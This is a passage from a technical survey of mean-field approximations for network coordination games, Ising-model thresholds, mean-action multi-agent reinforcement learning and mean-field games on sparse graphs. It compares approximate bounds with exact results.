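(d − 1) tanh(β/2) = 1,

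distant agents begin to matter as much as near ones, and the population can hold a convention. Gheissari, Perkins and Yap (2025), in *Fixed-magnetization Ising on random graphs up to reconstruction*, give this threshold as 2 artanh(1/(d − 1)), and *Computational thresholds for the fixed-magnetization Ising model* (2021) writes it as ln(d/(d − 2)), which is the same number.

| Degree | Mean field | Independent neighbours, share left random | Exact |
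|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (ring) | 1 | never | never |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.200 | 0.221 | 0.223 |
| 100 | 0.0200 | 0.0202 | 0.0202 |

The third column averages the logit rule over independent neighbours, as on the ring. This removes about three quarters of the error at degree 4 and about nine tenths at degree 10. Most of the error in the threshold therefore comes from replacing a random share with its mean, and the rest comes from correlation.

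At β = 0.6 and degree 4, the mean-field equation predicts a lasting majority of 83% where none exists. At β = 0.75, the lasting majority is 80%, not the predicted 93%. *An edge-bicolored graph approach to the Ising model on random regular graphs* (2026) finds that, just past the threshold, m grows as the square root of the distance from it, as in the mean-field equation, but with a larger coefficient (2.35 compared with 1.73 at degree 4). The mean-field equation therefore describes fairly well how a convention emerges, but puts the threshold at too low a β.

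Differences in degree can hide the error. *Distribution of the magnetization of the critical Ising model* (2026) gives the exact threshold on an Erdős–Rényi graph with mean degree d̄ as 2 artanh(1/d̄). For a mean degree of 4 this is 0.51, almost the same as the representative agent's 0.50. Using a separate equation for each degree should improve the prediction, but it lowers it to 0.40. With summed payoffs, well-connected agents respond more sharply and make conventions easier to sustain, while the randomness of small neighbourhoods and the correlations make them harder to sustain. The representative-agent approximation leaves out all these effects, and the resulting errors nearly cancel. For random graphs with several fixed degrees, *Ferromagnetic Ising Model on multiregular random graphs* (2024) shows that the threshold lies between those of regular graphs with the smallest and largest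 degrees.

### The time to change convention

On random regular graphs, the threshold also determines how long a population's starting state matters. Gheissari and colleagues note that below the threshold, a population gets close to its long-run distribution from any starting state after about N log N revisions, or log N units of time. Above it, the time needed from the worst starting states grows exponentially with N, because the population must pass through a very unlikely even split to change convention.

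Here the mean-field formula can be badly wrong even when it gets the conventions nearly right. It estimates the probability of an average m by counting the configurations with that average and assuming that links match as often as they would between independent agents. Up to a constant factor, this gives

exp{N [S(m) + βd(1 + m²)/4]},

where S(m) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x), with x = (1 + m)/2, is the entropy of one agent's choice. Gheissari and colleagues prove the correct formula for every m, for β up to a second, higher threshold. We can compare the two at degree 10 and β = 0.32.

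| | Mean field | Exact formula |
|---|---|---|
| Share playing the majority action | 94.5% | 93.4% |
| ln(probability of the usual share ÷ probability of an even split), per agent | 0.154 | 0.094 |
| The same ratio for 100 agents | about 5 million | about 12,000 |

The time to change convention is at least roughly of the order of this ratio, so even with only 100 agents the mean-field estimate is some 400 times too high. At an even split, agents cluster, so 58% of links match at this β, whereas the formula assumes half. This clustering makes an even split much more likely than the formula implies. Near either convention there is little room for clustering, because nearly everyone already plays the same action.

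A population that starts at random has no convention to give up and may settle much sooner. Gheissari and colleagues prove that it approaches the long-run distribution in less than exponential time when β is below 1/(4√(d − 1)). For degrees of 66 and above, this bound is higher than the threshold at which conventions appear. At degree 100, the threshold is 0.0202 and the bound is 0.025.

### When one convention is better

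In the coordination game from the first section, B is the better choice when more than a third of an agent's neighbours play it. Suppose β is 10 and everyone starts with A.

The representative-agent equation for the share y playing B is dy/dt = σ(10(3y − 1)) − y. It has a stable rest point near zero, so B never catches on unless an outside event lifts its share above about 31%.

On a ring, B takes over fairly quickly. An A agent with two A neighbours picks B by mistake about once in 22,000 revisions. With probability 2/3, one of its neighbours revises before the agent can correct the mistake. That neighbour sees one B and one A, so it almost certainly chooses B. The two B agents then support each other, and the block grows at each end by about one agent per unit of time. On a large ring, mistakes start such blocks in many places. Half the ring plays B after about 150 units of time, whether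 there are ten thousand agents or ten million.

On a complete graph, one agent's mistake does not help its neighbours switch. About 31% of the population would have to play B at once for the rest to follow, and the waiting time for this grows roughly as exp(1.04N). For 100 agents that is about 10⁴⁵ units of time, so the mean-field equation is right in practice.

*Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (Ellison, 1993) drew this contrast for players who usually choose a best response but sometimes experiment. In a large population where anyone can meet anyone, history largely determines which convention we observe. When players meet only a small set of neighbours, we can more reasonably expect the risk-dominant action, which is the better reply to an opponent who plays each action half the time. Here B is both risk-dominant and better for everyone, but the action that is best for everyone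 isn't always risk-dominant. Konno and Ioannides show that when it isn't, it disappears from the long-run distribution on a ring as β grows.

Local interaction can even make mistakes unnecessary. Blume considers agents on a square lattice who always choose a best response, in a game where one action is better if at least one of an agent's four neighbours plays it. Two adjacent players of that action are enough to convert a population of any size. A single player is enough with probability 4/5, because the player and its four neighbours are equally likely to revise first, and only the player would switch back. In a mean-field equation, two players in a large population would have no effect.

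### Which networks are slow

A ring and a complete graph differ both in the number of neighbours and in how the links are arranged. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, show that the arrangement matters more. They study logit choice with summed payoffs and ask how long the population takes to reach the state where everyone plays the risk-dominant action, here B, from the worst starting point. For large β, the time grows exponentially in β times a number Γ*, which depends on the network and on the size of B's advantage:

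1. Choose an order in which the agents switch from A to B, one at a time.
2. After each switch, count the links between an A and a B, and subtract an allowance for every B player that reflects B's advantage.
3. Note the highest value along the way, and find the order that makes this highest value as low as possible.
4. Repeat this for every subgroup of agents, with everyone outside the subgroup already playing B. The largest result is Γ*.

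On a ring, agents can switch in the order in which they sit, with never more than two links between an A and a B, so Γ* stays below 2 however many agents there are. On a complete graph, any order passes through a stage where a large part of the population disagrees with the rest. The table gives the results for other networks. In the small-world networks, agents on a D-dimensional grid also have random contacts, with a probability proportional to distance^(−r).

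| Network | Γ* as N grows |
|---|---|
| Grids and other networks with links only between nearby points | Stays bounded |
| Small world, long links rare (r ≥ D) | At least of order log N / log log N |
| Small world, long links common (r < D), small advantage | At least proportional to N |
| Random regular graph, advantage not too large | At least proportional to N |

For the game above, the last row applies from degree 4 upwards, so the waiting time on a random regular graph of degree 4 is exponential in N. On a square lattice, where everyone also has four neighbours, the waiting time has a bound that doesn't depend on N. The representative-agent equation is the same for both networks and predicts that A will last for ever. It describes the random graph correctly for an exponentially long time, but fails on the lattice.

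In the small-world networks with rare long links, B spreads across most of the network as it would on a grid. Small, tightly connected groups then delay the last stage, because their members mostly observe each other. A representative-agent model misses this delay because it has no such groups.

The individual-level equations can describe part of this process. If two adjacent agents on the ring play B, the equations predict that B will spread to the neighbours on either side, much as in the actual process. But if everyone starts by playing A, everyone keeps playing A, because the equations contain no random mistakes that could produce the first B players.

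A bounded waiting time can still be very long. Montanari and Saberi's bound for grids in two or more dimensions grows as B's advantage shrinks, because a block of B players must then be larger before it can expand. Their formula describes the limit of large β on a given network and omits factors that matter when β is smaller. Their proof of exponential waiting times is more general. It covers a wide class of noisy best-response rules, including simultaneous revision as in Ellison's model, on regular graphs where every small group has enough neighbours outside it.

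### Right to leading order

The mean-field formula for the long-run distribution becomes accurate in a limited sense when agents have many neighbours. The constant Z is useful for making this precise, since its logarithm determines quantities such as the expected number of matching links. For any probability distribution over configurations,

ln Z ≥ β × (expected number of matching links) + entropy,

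with equality only for the true long-run distribution. The mean-field formula maximises the right-hand side over distributions in which all agents choose independently. It therefore never exceeds ln Z, and the gap measures how far the best independent distribution is from the true one.

Basak and Mukherjee (2015), in *Universality of the mean-field for the Potts model*, prove that the gap divided by N goes to zero if the average degree grows without limit, with β scaled in inverse proportion to it. Their theorem also covers the Potts model, which extends the Ising model to more than two actions. On regular graphs, the condition amounts to θ(W) going to zero, as in the bounds for the individual-level equations. The degree may grow slowly. For example, the theorem applies to hypercubes of increasing dimension, where each agent has only 20 neighbours when there are a million agents. It does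 not apply to random graphs of fixed degree or to grids of fixed dimension, and on sparse graphs the formula is in general wrong even to leading order.

"Leading order" means that the error in ln Z is small compared with N, but it may still grow with N. Waiting times depend exponentially on such quantities, so a small relative error in the exponent can cause a large error in the waiting time. For 10,000 agents on a random regular graph of degree 100, with β = 0.032, the mean-field formula gives about 1,535 for the logarithm of the ratio between the usual share and an even split, while the correct value is about 1,474. This 4% error changes the ratio by a factor of more than 10²⁶.

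The formula can also give ln Z accurately when the independent distribution behind it misdescribes the population. Above the threshold, the true distribution is divided equally between two conventions, so any two agents are strongly correlated. An independent distribution can describe only one of these conventions, which adds an error of only ln 2 to the formula, negligible compared with N.

Basak and Mukherjee go further and state that if degrees are large and nearly equal, the population average is almost always close to one of the two mean-field values. As printed, this cannot hold for all such graphs. For example, if a population consists of two equal groups, with everyone linked to everyone in their own group and no one in the other, each group settles on its own convention. Half the time the two conventions are opposite, so the population average is close to zero. The formula for ln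 Z remains correct to leading order, because it only adds up the two groups' contributions. The claim about the average requires a network that doesn't split so easily into separate groups.

Results of this kind give little information about the size of fluctuations at the threshold itself. *Distribution of the magnetization of the critical Ising model* derives the distribution of the population average there for sparse random graphs. Even in the limit of a large population, the distribution is not the bell curve that a sum of nearly independent choices would produce. On random regular graphs the limiting distribution is the same for almost every graph, but on Erdős–Rényi graphs it varies from one graph to another, even at the same mean degree.

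## Bounds cited in multi-agent reinforcement learning and mean-field games

Papers on large multi-agent systems often justify averaging over neighbours with results from two other literatures. The first studies learned value functions that take the mean action of an agent's neighbours as input instead of their separate actions. The second is the theory of mean-field games, where a policy computed for an infinite population is nearly optimal in a finite one. Neither gives a bound on the path of learners on a sparse network, which is what people who cite these results usually want.

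### The mean action

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the environment usually has a state s that changes over time. A Q-value estimates the payoff from an action plus the discounted payoffs that follow, and it depends on the simultaneous actions of all agents. With 20 neighbours and five actions each, an agent faces about 10¹⁴ combinations of its neighbours' actions, far too many to learn separately.

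Yang, Luo and colleagues (2018), in *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a shortcut on which many later methods build. They first assume that the Q-value is an average of terms for pairs of agents:

Qᵢ(s, a₁, …, a_N) = (1/dᵢ) Σⱼ qᵢ(s, aᵢ, aⱼ).

They then write each neighbour's action aⱼ as an indicator vector, with a 1 in the position of the action played and 0 elsewhere. The average of these vectors is the mean action āᵢ, whose entries are the shares of neighbours who play each action. With δⱼ = aⱼ − āᵢ, a Taylor expansion around the mean action gives

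qᵢ(aⱼ) = qᵢ(āᵢ) + ∇qᵢ(āᵢ)·δⱼ + ½Rⱼ,

where Rⱼ = δⱼ·Hⱼδⱼ, and Hⱼ is the matrix of second derivatives of qᵢ at some point between āᵢ and aⱼ. When we average over neighbours, the first-order term disappears because the deviations δⱼ add up to zero:

Qᵢ = qᵢ(s, aᵢ, āᵢ) + (1/(2dᵢ)) Σⱼ Rⱼ.

Yang and colleagues drop the last term. The agent then needs a value only for each possible mean action, and with 20 neighbours and five actions there are 10,626 of those.

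To justify dropping the remainder, they prove that each Rⱼ lies between −2M and 2M, where M limits how fast the gradient of qᵢ can change. They add that the remainders of similar neighbours tend to cancel. The bound on the total error is therefore M, whether the agent has two neighbours or two thousand. A slightly more careful calculation gives

|error| ≤ (M/2) [1 − Σ_b āᵢ(b)²],

which is small if nearly all neighbours do the same thing, but still doesn't depend on their number.

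The remainders also don't have to cancel. Suppose there are two actions, with x = 1 for A and x = 0 for B, and q(x) = x². If half the neighbours play A, the true average of q is 1/2, but its value at the mean action is 1/4. The remainders are all positive, so they can't cancel, and the gap is 1/4 for any number of neighbours.

The same example shows why this error is artificial. Nobody can play x = 1/2, so the values of q between 0 and 1 have no meaning in the game. We could equally have chosen q(x) = x, which agrees with x² at both actions and leaves no remainder. In general, with finitely many actions,

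qᵢ(aⱼ) = Σ_b aⱼ(b) qᵢ(b)

holds exactly, because only one entry of aⱼ is 1. The average over neighbours is then Σ_b āᵢ(b) qᵢ(b). Given the pairwise split, averaging the actions that neighbours actually took loses nothing, and the Taylor expansion is unnecessary. It matters only for continuous actions, such as how much to contribute to a common pot, where the curvature of the payoff is real.

### Where the mean action does lose something

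The pairwise split is exact for the network games in the earlier sections, where an agent's payoff is an average over its links and no state changes over time. It can fail when actions affect the future. If a pasture collapses when more than half of the herders overgraze, the effect of one herder's action on future payoffs depends on what the others do together, even if the immediate payoffs add up over pairs.

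The algorithm is more flexible than its derivation, because it learns a general function of āᵢ, for instance with a neural network. For example, the mean action determines the payoff of the joint project that succeeds when at least three of four neighbours cooperate, even though that payoff is not a sum over pairs. Yang and colleagues tested a payoff of this kind in their "Gaussian squeeze" task, where up to 1,000 agents each choose a number from 0 to 9 and the common reward depends on how close the total comes to a target. The mean-action methods learned the task with 500 and 1,000 agents, while the four baselines failed. The mean action wouldn't be enough if the project needed one particular neighbour to cooperate, because it doesn't show which neighbours cooperated.

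Timing is also a problem, because agents choose simultaneously and can't respond to an average that doesn't exist yet. Yang and colleagues therefore made each agent's policy depend on its neighbours' previous mean action. Suppose two linked agents want to match, and one has just played A and the other B. If β is high, each almost certainly copies the other's last action, so they keep swapping actions and failing to match.

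A past average comes from actual neighbours, so it preserves correlation that an expected average would remove. This may explain why the "mean field" method of Yang and colleagues did not produce the mean-field threshold in the matching game of the previous section. On a 20 × 20 grid, they found that the population holds a convention below a temperature, 1/β, of about 1.2, in agreement with a standard simulation. The representative-agent equation gives a threshold of 2 for agents with four neighbours, and the exact value for an infinite square lattice is 1/ln(1 + √2), or about 1.13. Their learners avoided the mean-field error because they responded to what their own neighbours had just done, which is close to logit choice.

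People sometimes cite the convergence theorem in the 2018 paper as support for the approximation. Under the theorem, the learned values converge to those of a Nash equilibrium, and the result has no term for the number of neighbours. The theorem assumes that every stage of the game has an equilibrium that is either best for everyone or a saddle point, a condition that Yang and colleagues call strong. The proof also relies on the softmax responses being a contraction, which they show for temperatures above K/2, where K limits how fast the Q-function changes with the actions. But another assumption makes the temperature fall to zero, and the contraction argument no longer applies once the temperature is below K/2.

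### Unequal neighbours and idle agents

Recent criticism has mostly concerned the mean action as a summary, not the remainder. In *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2025) object that the mean action treats all neighbours as equally important and can change drastically between rounds if there are only two neighbours. They also report that the method fails quickly if agents join after training.

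Ma and colleagues instead use a weighted mean. For each neighbour, an agent compares its policy given the plain average of its neighbours' actions with its policy given that neighbour's action alone. The more the policy changes, the more weight the neighbour gets. They trained the method in battles with 64 agents on each side and tested it with up to 400, where it did better than the plain mean. The same expansion works because the weights add up to 1, and they again bound the remainder only by a constant.

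*Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning without Synchrony* (Shan Yang, 2026) identifies a different gap, which is that the mean action is undefined when some agents are idle in a round and take no action. Using their most recent actions instead leaves a bias that doesn't vanish as N grows. For example, if the probability of cooperating has risen from 0.2 to 0.6 since half the agents last acted, the average including old actions is about 0.4 instead of 0.6, whatever the population size. This problem doesn't arise in asynchronous logit choice, because an agent who isn't revising is still playing its last action and its neighbours still receive payoffs from it.

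Yang replaces the mean action with the distribution of agents over states, which is defined whether or not they act. The resulting equilibrium is within order 1/√N of optimal for each agent, a bound from the theory of mean-field games applied here to agents who act at different times. The proof assumes that the agents are exchangeable, which in practice means that everyone interacts with everyone. It also assumes that the population doesn't influence individual transitions too strongly, and that crowding makes a state less attractive, which rules out coordination games.

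### How good a limit equilibrium is in a finite game

A mean-field game has infinitely many agents, each with a state that changes over time. An agent's rewards and transitions depend on its state, its action and the distribution of states in the population. An equilibrium consists of a policy and a path of that distribution. The policy must be optimal for an agent who takes the path as given, and the path must be the one that results when everyone uses the policy.

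Theorists judge the policy in a game with N agents by its exploitability, the most that one agent could gain by switching to another policy while everyone else keeps to this one. The standard result is that exploitability is of order 1/√N. Yardim, Goldman and He (2024), in *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?*, state the two assumptions behind it. The game must be symmetric, so that all agents face the same rules, and anonymous, so that an agent's payoff doesn't change if any of the others trade places. Anonymity holds on the complete graph but usually fails on a sparse network, where an agent's payoff can change when a neighbour trades places with a non-neighbour.

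The proof compares payoffs in the finite game, J, with payoffs against the limit path, V. If π* is the equilibrium policy and π′ is any other, the gain from switching satisfies

J(π′) − J(π*) ≤ [V(π′) − V(π*)] + |J(π′) − V(π′)| + |J(π*) − V(π*)|.

The bracket is at most zero because π* is optimal against the limit path. The other two terms are small because the distribution of N agents stays within order 1/√N of that path, and one deviating agent shifts the distribution by only about 1/N.

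Over many rounds, the initial fluctuation may grow. Let L be the largest factor by which a difference between two population distributions can increase in one round. For a game of H rounds, Yardim and colleagues bound the exploitability by order

H² (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) / √N.

If L is 1, this is H³/√N, so doubling the horizon from 10 to 20 rounds requires 64 times as many agents for the same guarantee. If L is 2, the same doubling requires about 17 million times as many.

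### Games where the limit fails

Yardim and colleagues prove that the exponential growth in this bound does occur in the worst case, although bounds like this are often far too pessimistic, as the earlier comparison with the contact model showed.

In their example, agents start on the left or the right with equal probability. Each chooses between two actions, passes through an intermediate state, and then returns to one side, with a strong tendency to join the larger group. An infinite population stays split exactly in half, and in the only equilibrium everyone chooses between the actions at random. In a finite population, the first random draw leaves an imbalance of about 1/√N, which grows fivefold with every return. Soon everyone is on the same side, where the rewards make random choice a poor policy.

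A larger population only delays this. An imbalance of 1/√N becomes large after about four returns with a million agents, and after about thirteen with 10¹⁸. Unless N is at least of order 2^H, each agent could gain an amount proportional to H by deviating. Each round's reward is at most 1, so this is the largest possible gain under any policy, up to a constant factor.

The finite game does have a good approximate equilibrium. Yardim and colleagues note that a different policy, the same in every round, has an exploitability per round of at most order log²N/H. That policy is suited to a situation that doesn't occur in the limit game.

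In games without a final round, agents discount future rewards by a factor γ per round. If differences between distributions never grow, exploitability is at most of order (1 − γ)⁻³/√N. Without that condition, Yardim and colleagues construct games for each γ above 0.71 in which exploitability falls no faster than N^(−log₂(1/γ)).

| Discount factor γ | Exploitability falls no faster than | Increase in N needed to halve this lower bound |
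|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | N^(−0.42) | 5 times |
| 0.9 | N^(−0.15) | 96 times |
| 0.99 | N^(−0.0145) | 6 × 10²⁰ times |

At the usual rate of 1/√N, halving the approximation error takes four times as many agents. A citation of "the 1/√N bound" is incomplete without the horizon and a reason to think that fluctuations don't grow. One common and sufficient reason is that the population affects only agents' rewards, not their individual transitions.

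### Incentives are not a forecast

Even a good bound limits only what an agent could gain by deviating from the equilibrium. Unlike the theorems on population paths, it does not describe how the population changes over time, and learners may never reach the equilibrium or may leave it.

In the coordination game from the first section, "everyone plays A" is an exact Nash equilibrium on any graph, so its exploitability is zero. Yet agents on a ring who use logit choice with β = 10 soon abandon A for B. Similarly, universal defection is an equilibrium of the donation game on every graph, but cooperation can take over under death-birth imitation.

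The path can also be right when nobody's behaviour is close to optimal, as in the voter model, where agents ignore payoffs altogether.

### A game on a graph that can be solved exactly

Lacker and Soret (2020), in *A Case Study on Stochastic Games on Large Graphs in Mean Field*, study a game in which we can compare the equilibrium on a graph with its mean-field limit. Each player v has a position X_v on a line and steers it at a speed α_v, while random noise also pushes it around:

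dX_v = α_v dt + σ dW_v.

Steering is costly, and at the final time T the player also pays for its distance from the average position X̄_v of its neighbours. It minimises

½ E[ ∫₀ᵀ α_v² dt + c (X_v(T) − X̄_v(T))² ].

In an infinite well-mixed population that starts at zero, the average position stays at zero. Each player can therefore ignore everyone else and steer towards zero at the speed

α = −c x / (1 + c(T − t)),

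where x is its own position. This is the mean-field policy.

Lacker and Soret find an exact equilibrium on transitive graphs, which look the same from every vertex. Examples include rings and grids whose opposite edges are joined. Each player benefits from watching the whole network, not just its neighbours, because it wants to end up near its neighbours, who want to end up near theirs.

The solution depends on the graph only through the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, a matrix built from the links. As the graph grows, these eigenvalues concentrate at a single value if and only if the degree d grows without limit, and only then is the mean-field game the right limit. The error in the variance of positions and in the average cost is at most of order 1/d. On sparse graphs, positions always vary more than the mean-field game predicts. In Lacker and Soret's numerical results for grids of one, two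 and four dimensions, this excess variance shrinks as the dimension and the number of neighbours increase.

The ring is simple enough to work out. The table uses c = T = σ = 1 and many players, all starting at zero.

| | Mean-field prediction | Everyone on the ring uses the mean-field policy | Equilibrium on the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of final position | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Cost per player | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
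| Saving from the best deviation | 0 | 0.03 | 0 |

If everyone uses the mean-field policy, the positions vary exactly as predicted, because each player responds only to its own position. But the cost is over a third higher than predicted, because the average position of a player's two neighbours is rarely zero. In the actual equilibrium, players follow their neighbours instead of the centre, so they spread out more but their costs are lower. The mean-field policy is within 0.03 of optimal for every player on the ring, although the mean-field game predicts both the variance and the cost of the equilibrium incorrectly.

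### How close to optimal, and at what degree

For any graph, transitive or not, Lacker and Soret prove that a player with d neighbours can save at most

σ² [cT/(1 + cT)] √(cT(2 + cT)/d)

by abandoning the mean-field policy when everyone else uses it. With the same settings as in the table, this is 0.87/√d, or 0.087 for a player with 100 neighbours.

The true saving is smaller and falls faster. A deviating player gains only by following the average of its neighbours, who are independent of each other because they all ignore their surroundings. The variance of that average is proportional to 1/d, and with quadratic costs so is the saving. If everyone starts at zero, solving the deviating player's problem gives exactly

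(σ²/(4d)) [cT/(1 + cT)]²,

which is 1/(16d) here, or 0.0006 with 100 neighbours. The general bound is more than a hundred times too large in this case.

### Correlation that fades with distance

On a transitive graph, Lacker and Soret also bound the covariance between two players who are r links apart in equilibrium:

|Cov(X_u(t), X_v(t))| ≤ 2σ²t γʳ [1 + r(1 − γ)] / [d(1 − γ)²], with γ = cT/(1 + cT).

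Here γ is not a discount factor. Because the degree d is in the denominator, even neighbours are nearly independent when every player has many of them. On a sparse graph, the bound is small only when γʳ is small, so only distant players become nearly independent. With the settings above, the bound for a ring is 0.02 for players ten links apart but 3 for neighbours, which is uninformative because the variance is 0.59.

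Two random players on a large sparse graph are usually far apart, so the distribution of positions across the population is predictable. It still differs from the mean-field prediction, as it does in the contact model on a ring.

*Stochastic Games on Large Sparse Graphs* (Neuman and Tuschmann, 2026) extends this analysis beyond the quadratic model. Players may differ from each other, and the graph may be non-transitive or infinite. Payoffs must be strongly concave, and best responses must form a contraction, so that a change in the others' strategies produces a smaller change in the response. The game then has a unique equilibrium, and if the players' individual noise is independent, correlations decay exponentially with distance.

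The main idea is to compute the equilibrium by repeated best responses. After k rounds, a player's strategy depends only on players at most k links away, a set similar to the information sets used earlier to bound covariance. If each round multiplies the error by q < 1, the error after k rounds is of order qᵏ. One can therefore approximate a player's equilibrium strategy by solving a game on only the player's surroundings. Neuman and Tuschmann show that combining these local solutions gives an approximate equilibrium for the whole population. They also prove that if a sequence of finite graphs converges locally, meaning that the distribution of a random player's surroundings converges, then the equilibria converge too.

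This comes closest to replacing the mean-field limit on sparse graphs, but it is much less compact. With q = 1/2, ten rounds reduce the error about a thousandfold, and the local game then has 21 players on a ring and 118,097 on a tree where everyone has four neighbours.

The contraction condition also excludes many of the games where correlation matters most. A game with several stable conventions can't satisfy it, because a contraction has only one fixed point. For softmax responses in the coordination game with a threshold of two thirds, the comparable condition is β < 4/3, which is also the condition under which errors in the individual-level equations die out.

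### Every agent or most agents

"Approximate equilibrium" can mean that no agent has much to gain from deviating, or only that the average gain is small. Cont and Hu (2025) stress this difference in *Homogenization and Mean-Field Approximation for Multi-Player Games*. If the average gain among 10,000 agents is 0.01, there could be 100 agents who would each gain 1 while the rest would gain nothing.

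On networks with unequal degrees, the two definitions require different densities, as Lacker and Soret show for Erdős–Rényi graphs. For the mean-field policy to be nearly optimal for every player, the smallest degree has to grow, which happens if the mean degree is at least c log N for some constant c > 1. For the policy to be nearly optimal on average, the mean degree only has to grow without limit, however slowly. If the mean degree stays bounded, their theorem gives no information under either definition.

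In a graph of 10,000 players with a mean degree of 8, just below log N, about 130 players have only one or two neighbours. With the settings used for the ring, a player with one neighbour could save 0.06 by deviating, while the average saving is about 0.009. An economist interested in total cost can probably ignore the players with one or two neighbours, but the designer of a system in which any agent may defect from the assigned policy has to account for them.

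Cont and Hu bound the average gain for populations whose members differ in rewards, transitions and starting states. They divide the population into groups and give each group a representative, as in the block mean field described earlier. Their bound has one term for the finite size of the groups and another for the differences within them. Larger groups reduce the first term but usually increase the second. In a large population the first term becomes negligible, and choosing the best groups is closely related to K-means clustering, a standard method of grouping data points around a few centres.

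Graphon games take the division into groups to its limit. A graphon is a function W(x, y) that gives the density of links between players at positions x and y on the interval from 0 to 1. A player at x responds to a weighted population distribution,

z(x) = ∫₀¹ W(x, y) μ(y) dy,

where μ(y) is the distribution of states at position y. A constant W gives an ordinary mean-field game, and a W that is constant on blocks gives one representative per group. Neuman and Tuschmann recount that Francesca Parise and Asuman Ozdaglar introduced static graphon games, whose equilibria are approximate equilibria of large finite network games.

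In *Learning Regularized Monotone Graphon Mean-Field Games* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2023), the definition of equilibrium in a graphon game requires the policy to be optimal for all players except a set of measure zero. A hundred unusual agents form such a set when the population grows without limit, so the definition does not guarantee that the policy is optimal for them.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a learning algorithm approaches the graphon equilibrium at a rate of about 1/√T after T iterations. Estimating the values of actions from data adds further errors of about 1/√K + 1/N for K episodes and N sampled agents. The 1/N term measures how well the algorithm finds the equilibrium of the infinite game. It does not bound the error of the mean-field approximation in a network of N agents, so one needs a separate result to apply the equilibrium to a finite graph.

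Results that use the ordinary graphon limit cannot help on a sparse graph. If N agents each have a fixed degree d, the density of links is about d/N, which goes to zero as N grows. A ring, a square lattice and a random regular graph of degree 4 therefore all have the same limit, W = 0, in which no agents interact.
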